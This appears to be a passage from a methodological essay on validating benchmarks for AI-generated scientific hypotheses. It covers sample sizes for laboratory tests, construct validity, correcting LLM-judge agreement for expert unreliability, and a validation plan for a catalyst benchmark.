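The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all three measures before the experiments, and lower afterward. Effectiveness is the most informative measure, because reviewers first guessed whether a method would work and later saw the results. Before the experiments, one reviewer wrote that the merit of an AI idea was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". On average, the reviewers' guesses were about right for human ideas and almost two points too high for AI ideas.

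It is less certain that the human ideas were better in the end. They scored significantly higher on all three measures when each review was counted separately, but the four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, none of the differences was significant. The 43 ideas were still enough to show that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, because comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes much of the variation between ideas.

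Differences in effort may explain part of the loss. Researchers spent an average of 113 hours on each human idea and 94 on each AI idea, although reviewers thought both groups followed their ideas equally faithfully. Six AI ideas also called for human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

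The study is the best support for the experiment-only view, because scores before and after the experiments were only weakly related in most cases. A laboratory would have gained little by using the early scores to choose among these ideas. However, the later scores are still reviewers' opinions. These reviewers were better informed because they had seen results, but a reviewer can also mark down a sound idea because the paper about it is poor.

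### Why a laboratory cannot serve as a leaderboard

If experiments are the best test, the obvious benchmark would have each system propose hypotheses, test them all and rank the systems by their success rates. The trouble is the number of tests. To compare two systems with true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

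tests. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which is the usual target and goes by the name of 80% power. For success rates of 30% and 20%,

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.21 + 0.16)}{0.01} \approx 290$$

So a laboratory would need about 290 tests for each system, or 2,900 for a leaderboard of ten.

| Success rates | Tests per system |
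|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 40 |
| 30% and 10% | 59 |
| 30% and 20% | 290 |
| 30% and 25% | 1,250 |

The leukemia result, three successes in five, is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. Experiments this small can reveal very large differences between systems, but leaderboards usually have to separate systems that perform similarly.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Ripasudil and Y-27632 act on the same enzyme, so the second success was more likely given the first, and together they provide less evidence than two unrelated successes would.

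The cost of testing a hypothesis depends on the field. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour, a $600 bonus for finishing and $50 for each review, or roughly $2,850 per idea before computing costs. At that price, testing 290 ideas from one system would cost over $800,000 and take about 15 years of full-time work, even though these projects needed no laboratory.

Systems also change faster than experiments finish. FutureHouse took only two and a half months to go from conceiving Robin to submitting the paper, but Robin's hypotheses came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which was over a year old when *Nature* published the paper.

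Finally, an experiment can fail even when the hypothesis is right. The drug that Guan and colleagues used against Co-Scientist's third target did not reduce scarring and was toxic to the cells, so a less toxic drug against the same target might have worked. Drugs against one of the scientist's two targets had reduced liver scarring in two kinds of laboratory mice, but the one in this study did not reduce it in the organoids, so either the mice or the organoids were misleading. Practical constraints also affect how a hypothesis is tested. Robin recommended testing uptake with fragments of real retinal cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they were easier to get.

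Experimental errors make it harder to tell two systems apart. Suppose an experiment detects 70% of the true hypotheses and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. Two systems whose hypotheses are true 30% and 20% of the time would then have observed success rates of 24.5% and 18%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.5, and the number of tests needed per system to detect it rises from 290 to about 620.

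Even if laboratory tests were perfectly accurate, ranking AI systems by success rate would favor small variations on known drugs over new mechanisms, as would any benchmark that rewards only probable explanations. The ranking would need to adjust for difficulty, and people would have to agree on how to rate difficulty.

### Automated laboratories, shared records and small samples

Automation partly answers the objection about numbers. The idea is older than LLMs. In 2010, *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* described a system that forms hypotheses, tests them with robots and learns from the results. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* reported on a much larger attempt. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks to look for cheaper mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed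 the experiments, read the results and planned the next round. It cut the cost by 40% from the best earlier result, and the accompanying preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, also reports 27% more protein per liter. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the lab tested more than 36,000 mixtures over two months.

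At 290 tests each, that would be enough to compare over 120 systems. But the tests evaluated mixtures, which are closer to research ideas than to hypotheses, and each gave a number that the next round could improve on. Few hypotheses can be tested this way. An experiment on a catalyst that slows over time may need weeks of continuous running, and automation cannot shorten a clinical trial to a day. Automated laboratories could support a leaderboard for a narrow class of problems, as measured protein structures do for protein folding, without helping much elsewhere.

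Pooling results from many laboratories would be another way to reach 290. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes the current cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revision as often anecdotal, and proposes that AI keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Today's results can't simply be added up. The leukemia, liver and first GPT-4 tests had eight successes in 20, or 40%, but that figure combines tests of drugs with tests of targets, and hypotheses picked by a panel with complete lists. A useful record would have to include every hypothesis the system proposed, who chose among them, the failures, the comparison and the raw data, so that others could check results like ripasudil's. Laboratories have little reason to publish their failures, and companies have some reason to keep theirs private.

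The most practical approach is to use a few experiments to check a cheaper score, then use that score for everything else. A laboratory could have an LLM judge rate a thousand hypotheses, then test some with high ratings and some with low ones. If half of the high-rated hypotheses and a tenth of the low-rated ones were true, testing about 17 from each group would probably be enough to show that the ratings help predict which hypotheses are true. Ranking two similar systems would take far more tests, because the expected difference between them is much smaller.

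Experiments can show whether a judge's rankings help only if the laboratory also tests some hypotheses that the judge ranked low. Robin's researchers took the top five in the first round, and the leukemia panel picked the candidates it thought most promising. That makes sense in a search for a drug, but it leaves no low-ranked hypotheses for comparison. Testing a small random sample of the rest would provide that comparison, though the laboratory would have to run some experiments that will probably fail.

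A model could also score a hypothesis by predicting the experiment's result, which would cost less than running the experiment. Si and colleagues suggest training models on past outcomes to do this. *SciPredict* (2026) tested LLMs on 405 prediction tasks from recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%, but the experts were much better at judging when they would be right. Their accuracy was about 5% on outcomes they thought nobody could predict without the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed around 20% however confident they were. For now, an expert's confidence is a better guide than a model's to which experiments a laboratory can skip.

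## How to show that a score is valid

Before a laboratory can check a score against a few experiments, the score's developers have to say what it measures. "Quality" is too vague because no experiment measures it. Psychologists have worked on the same problem since the 1950s. They had tests for anxiety and intelligence, but no indisputable measure of either to compare the tests with.

### Construct validity

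*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a quality that a tester assumes people have and that shows in their test results. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures that quality.

In their example, a test score correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no further justification if the score is used only to predict sweating. But a psychologist who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. No single result can do this, but several together support the anxiety interpretation. The score also correlates with other people's ratings of the students' tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety test (0.68), and hardly at all with social class or career aims.

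When a system recovers 39% of the planted rules in a hypothesis generation benchmark, the claim that it is good at generating hypotheses is an interpretation of that result and needs several kinds of evidence.

Cronbach and Meehl also warn that people can't agree on whether a test is valid unless they mean the same thing by the construct it is meant to measure. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes hidden hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid may convince the first that it isn't. Likewise, a researcher who wants explanatory power and one who insists on novelty could reach opposite verdicts on a benchmark from the same data.

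The lack of a perfect standard makes a score harder to validate, but not impossible. People first judged temperature by touch. Thermometers roughly agreed with touch, but they also agreed closely with one another and gave more regular results, so scientists came to trust them over touch. Expert ratings of hypotheses could serve as a similar starting point, and a score that predicted experimental results better than the experts did could eventually replace them.

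AI researchers have taken up these ideas only recently. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. It found some evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the papers, a comparison with similar benchmarks in 35.2%, and uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16.0%. The 53.4% is a loose count, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured what users want.

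*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how Wallach and colleagues separate the broad concept, the precise version of it that someone decides to measure, the instrument and the resulting measurements, which helps to locate a failure. For MechHypoBench, the broad concept is a good hypothesis, and the precise version is an explanation whose consequences hold under new conditions. The instrument is the tasks and the LLM that interprets the answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 49.3% on the hard tasks is a measurement. A chemist who objects that novelty is missing disagrees with the choice of concept, while one who objects that the LLM misreads chemistry disagrees with the instrument.

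### The kinds of evidence

*Content coverage* means that the tasks represent every part of the quality being measured, including the parts that are hard to score. A catalyst benchmark with good coverage would include every common way catalysts lose activity, cases where the data are not enough to identify the cause, and cases where a suspected cause has no effect. Benchmarks built from published papers tend to miss the last two because scientists mostly publish explanations that worked.

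*Reliability* means that repeated measurements agree. Benchmark makers could test it by running an agent several times, using a second judge, or reversing the order of two answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to measure. Expert opinion, the usual standard of comparison, is not very reliable. Bao and colleagues analyzed reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time.

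Convergent validity is agreement between measures of the same quality. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between two very similar methods and validity as agreement between two very different ones. Agreement between two LLM judges with the same instructions is therefore mostly evidence of reliability. Agreement between a judge and laboratory results would be much stronger evidence of validity.

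Jiang's HindSight study compared an LLM judge's overall ratings with scores based on later papers. For 51 of 100 ideas from the system that read papers, the two scores were both high or both low. Two unrelated scores would also agree on about 51, given how many ideas each method rated highly. Jiang regards the methods as complementary, since a judge can assess clarity and ambition. If so, neither score alone is a valid measure of an idea's overall quality.

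*Separation from other qualities*, or discriminant validity, means that the score doesn't simply track something else, such as fluency or length. Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings failed this test. Ratings of a child's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with ratings of the same child's honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates had apparently recorded a general impression of each child. An LLM judge might do the same, which would show if its novelty ratings correlated more strongly with its own soundness ratings than with experts' novelty ratings.

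Cronbach and Meehl show how to calculate the minimum share of a score's reliable variation that is irrelevant to what the score is meant to measure. If a creativity score correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with that knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the score's reliable variation is irrelevant. The same calculation would work for the correlation between a judge's quality score and the length of the hypothesis, provided that length is not part of quality.

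Two benchmarks can agree because they use the same scoring method, even if they measure different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if both used an LLM judge, but not if both targeted the same concept. None of the benchmarks measured hypothesis generation. If the pattern holds there, agreement between two benchmarks that use LLM judges may be weak evidence that they measure the same thing.

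A score has *predictive validity* if it forecasts a later outcome that matters. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer uses a block-arranging test only because it predicts how well workers will do the job. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves out comparison with a validated standard because none exists for loss of control. Hypothesis generation is better off because experiments can test at least some hypotheses.

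*Effects of optimization* are changes in what a score measures once people try to raise it. Cronbach and Meehl cite a rule that a test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves both the pupil's test score and schoolwork, but is a poor measure if coaching improves only the score. For a hypothesis benchmark, the equivalent of coaching would be training a model to raise its score, and the equivalent of schoolwork would be how well its hypotheses do in experiments or blind expert ratings.

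### Correcting for unreliable experts

When experts disagree, no judge can agree fully with all of them. In *InsightPro*, the experts' scores for 72 research ideas correlated with one another at 0.57, and the judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59. A reader could see 0.59 as a weak result or as proof that the judge is as good as an expert.

To calculate the highest correlation that a judge could reach, suppose each expert's score is the sum of a judgment that all the experts share and noise of the expert's own. A correlation of 0.57 between two experts then means that 57% of the variation in one expert's scores comes from the shared judgment. A judge that reproduced the shared judgment exactly would correlate with one expert at

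$$\sqrt{0.57} \approx 0.75$$

The observed 0.59 is about 78% of that ceiling. The general formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced, is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_{\text{judge}} \times R_{\text{expert}}}}$$

where each $R$ is a reliability, the correlation between two measurements of the same kind. A perfectly consistent judge has $R_{\text{judge}} = 1$.

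The 78% applies if Liu and colleagues compared the judge with one expert at a time. The average of several experts' scores is more reliable than one expert's scores, so comparing the judge with an average raises the ceiling. For $k$ experts whose scores correlate at $r$, the reliability of their average is $kr/(1 + (k-1)r)$.

| Compared with | Reliability | Ceiling | 0.59 as a share of the ceiling | Expected correlation for one more expert |
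|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.57 | 0.75 | 78% | 0.57 |
| The average of two | 0.73 | 0.85 | 69% | 0.64 |
| The average of three | 0.80 | 0.89 | 66% | 0.67 |

The last column shows how well another equally skilled expert would do. The judge's score of 0.59 is slightly better than that expert's if the comparison is with individual experts, and worse if it is with the average of three.

An LLM judge's correlation with the average of several experts shouldn't be compared with the correlation between two single experts, because averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports that two experts correlated at 0.56 on 50 research proposals and that the best three LLM judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. It concludes that the judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. But a third expert should correlate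 with that average at about 0.63, so the judges fall a little short. With 50 proposals the shortfall could be chance, and the conclusion may still be right. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) found that an LLM judge matched the average of 16 experts better than single experts matched one another, but a judge no better than one of the experts would do the same. A fairer method is to correlate each rater with the average of the others, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) does.

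The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The experts are equally reliable, and their errors are independent of one another and of the judge's. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that other kinds of error can inflate a correlation as well as lower it. The correction would treat a shared taste for one system's format as truth.
- The judge is perfectly consistent. If two runs of the judge correlated at only 0.9, the ceiling for one expert would fall to 0.72, and 0.59 would be 82% of it.
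- The experts' correlation is accurate. If 0.57 were a single correlation over 72 ideas, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.39 to 0.71. The ceiling would then lie anywhere between 0.62 and 0.84, and the judge's share of it between 70% and 95%.

The correction formula can even produce correlations above 1, which are impossible. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulated small psychological experiments in which the true correlation was 0.80, and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. A benchmark's makers should therefore report the uncorrected correlation too.

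Correcting for noise also can't show whether the raters are judging the right thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Both groups' average ratings were reliable, so the correction would make both look like sound standards. A catalyst benchmark could have the same problem if its raters were scientists from other fields, who might consistently reward clear writing. Benchmark makers who report agreement with people should say who the raters were.

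### What evidence each design has

The table applies these kinds of evidence to one example of each design. The entries are judgments about the evidence available so far, and missing evidence doesn't mean that a benchmark would fail the test.

| Design | Coverage | Reliability | Agreement with other measures | Separation from other qualities | Prediction | After optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
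| Known answer (MechHypoBench) | Partial: simplified mechanisms | Partial: one interpreter | Lacks | Mixed: true mechanisms score high, but mismatched ones beat most agents on hard tasks | Lacks | Lacks |
| List of valid answers (HypoSpace) | Narrow: small artificial problems | Strong: a program does the counting | Weak: yeast results differed | Has: separates coverage from validity | Lacks | Training raised the score, with no outside check |
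| Later papers (HindSight) | Narrow: ten AI topics | Weak: results shift with the matching threshold | Fails: unrelated to a judge's overall rating | Doubtful: favors crowded topics | Partial: publication and citations, not truth | Lacks |
| Automatic novelty (perplexity) | Narrow: one sense of novelty | Strong: four models agreed | Fails: near chance against authors | Fails: nonsense can score high | Lacks | Lacks |
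| LLM judge (HypoArena) | Broad, but over a third is not science | Good for rankings, weak for single answers | Has for rankings, weaker in biomedicine | Partial: controls for answer order | Slight: higher ratings for accepted papers | Lacks |
| Simulator (EurekaBench) | Good but small: 26 open problems | Unknown: no agreement rate for the judges | Mixed: experts found some verdicts generous | Has: insight differs from prediction | Lacks | Score rose when an agent saw the questions |
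| Laboratory tests | Narrow: one disease at a time | Weak: repeated measurements varied | Lacks | Fails: a success may not support the explanation | Partial: cells, not patients | Lacks |

The prediction and optimization columns are the emptiest, and filling them takes experiments or training runs. Checking whether a score agrees with other measures would be much easier. For example, HypoArena's judge could compare the hypotheses that agents wrote for MechHypoBench, where the right mechanism is known. If the judge preferred the hypotheses with better consequence scores, that would support the validity of both benchmarks. This needs no new experiments, but groups would have to publish every answer and score instead of averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends this for AI benchmarks in general.

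### A validation plan for a catalyst benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has 200 cases in which a catalyst slows over time. For each case, an agent gets a table of measurements and writes an explanation, which an LLM judge scores from 0 to 100. Laboratories have established the cause in 120 cases and are still investigating the other 80. The benchmark's makers claim that the higher-scoring of two explanations for the same slowdown is more likely to survive an experiment designed to test it.

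That claim is specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong. Before collecting any data, the makers would publish the following plan, including the result at each step that would count against the benchmark.

1. **Coverage.** Three chemists who did not build the benchmark list the ways in which catalysts lose activity, and the makers compare the list with the cases. It would count against the benchmark if a common cause were missing or if one cause, such as blocked sites, accounted for most of the cases.
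2. **Controls.** For 50 cases with a known cause, the judge scores the true explanation, half of it, an explanation from another case and an empty answer. It also scores the true explanation in clumsy prose and a false one in polished prose. The scores should fall in the first four texts in that order, with the last two close together at the bottom. The benchmark would fail if the polished false explanation often beat the clumsy true one.
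3. **A known-better system.** The same agent tackles every case twice, once with the column that describes the catalyst's surface and once without it. The agent with more evidence should score clearly higher, by more than the difference between repeated runs.
4. **Blind experts.** Three chemists rate 100 explanations without knowing who or what wrote them. Half come from people, and an editor puts all of them into one style. The judge should correlate with the chemists' average about as well as another chemist would, which is 0.67 if the chemists correlate with one another at 0.57. It would count against the benchmark if the correlation were far lower, or if it vanished among explanations of equal length.
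5. **A dated forecast.** For the 80 open cases, the makers register each explanation, its score and the result it implies for an experiment that the laboratory has already planned, such as burning off deposits. When the results arrive, explanations with high scores should have predicted them more often than explanations with low scores.
6. **A small experimental sample.** The makers draw 17 explanations at random from the top fifth of scores and 17 from the bottom fifth, and a laboratory tests all of them without seeing the scores. The makers predict that about half of the high-scoring explanations and a tenth of the low-scoring ones will hold up.
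7. **Optimization.** The makers train an agent to raise its score, then repeat the blind ratings and the experiments on explanations from before and after training. If the score rises and the other results don't, the benchmark is unsafe as a training target, though it may still be useful for comparing systems that nobody has trained on it.

*ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) used a version of the graded control to check its scoring. The benchmark compares a model's predicted findings with a paper's conclusions. In the check, GPT-5 received random slices of each paper, and its scores rose with the share it received. This is useful evidence that the scoring responds to information from the paper, but GPT-5 also extracted the reference claims and judged the matches. The check doesn't show how the scoring would treat a sound hypothesis that isn't in the paper, which is why the catalyst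 plan also uses experts and experiments.

The known-better comparison follows an older practice in psychology, where a test of attitudes toward the church was supported by showing that members scored differently from people who never attended. Cronbach and Meehl add that scores matching attendance too closely would also be suspicious, because some people who stay away from church think well of it. Likewise, in the catalyst case, an agent without the surface column should still win sometimes.

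The experimental sample is small, but it can refute the makers' prediction that high-scoring explanations will hold up 40 percentage points more often than low-scoring ones. Suppose 5 of the 17 high-scoring explanations hold up, and 4 of the 17 low-scoring ones. The difference is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −24 to +35. The makers would have to withdraw their prediction, because 40 points lies outside that interval. They could not conclude that the score is useless, because a true difference of 20 points would still be compatible with the data.

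The makers should run the controls and the known-better comparison first, because both need only computing time, and further testing of a judge that gives higher scores to polished prose would waste chemists' time. The plan would establish validity only for catalysts. Using the same judge for Raynaud's disease would require repeating at least the blind ratings and the experiments.

### One benchmark or several scores

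The best argument for a single standard benchmark is that a field with dozens of them is unlikely to validate each one, because every step above takes work and money. If research groups agreed on one, they could pool their chemists, laboratories and money. Readers could also see progress at a glance, as they could with AlphaFold 2 in CASP.

Scores may also overlap more than their names suggest. Desai and colleagues found that a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark ranked models as similarly as two benchmarks of the same kind did. If the same were true of novelty, coverage and explanatory power, reporting all three scores would repeat the same information.

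A total score doesn't have to measure one thing either. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not occur together. Bean and colleagues accept that combining measures can help when no single one is adequate.

The best argument for several scores is that the qualities differ and people need them in different proportions. Bao and colleagues trained models on authors' ratings of novelty alone, and these models picked the more feasible of two hypotheses only 41% to 49% of the time, no better than guessing. A plant engineer with a slowing reactor, for instance, doesn't need a novel hypothesis.

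Any total score also depends on how its parts are weighted. Suppose 90% of system A's hypotheses fit the evidence and it finds 40% of the valid explanations, while the figures for system B are 60% and 80%. With equal weights, B scores higher, 70 to 65. If fitting the evidence counts double, A scores higher, 73 to 67. The Apgar score mostly avoids this problem because its users all want to find out quickly how a newborn is doing, whereas people who want hypotheses have different purposes.

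On balance, the case for several scores is stronger, but most of the benefits of a standard don't require a single total. Groups could share the tasks, the execution environment and the dated records, and report the same few scores for every system. One set of blind ratings and experiments could test all the scores, which would remove much of the objection about cost. Anyone with a specific use in mind could publish weights for combining the scores. Developers would probably still advertise whichever score ranked their system highest, so the organizers would have to publish every entry's full set of scores.
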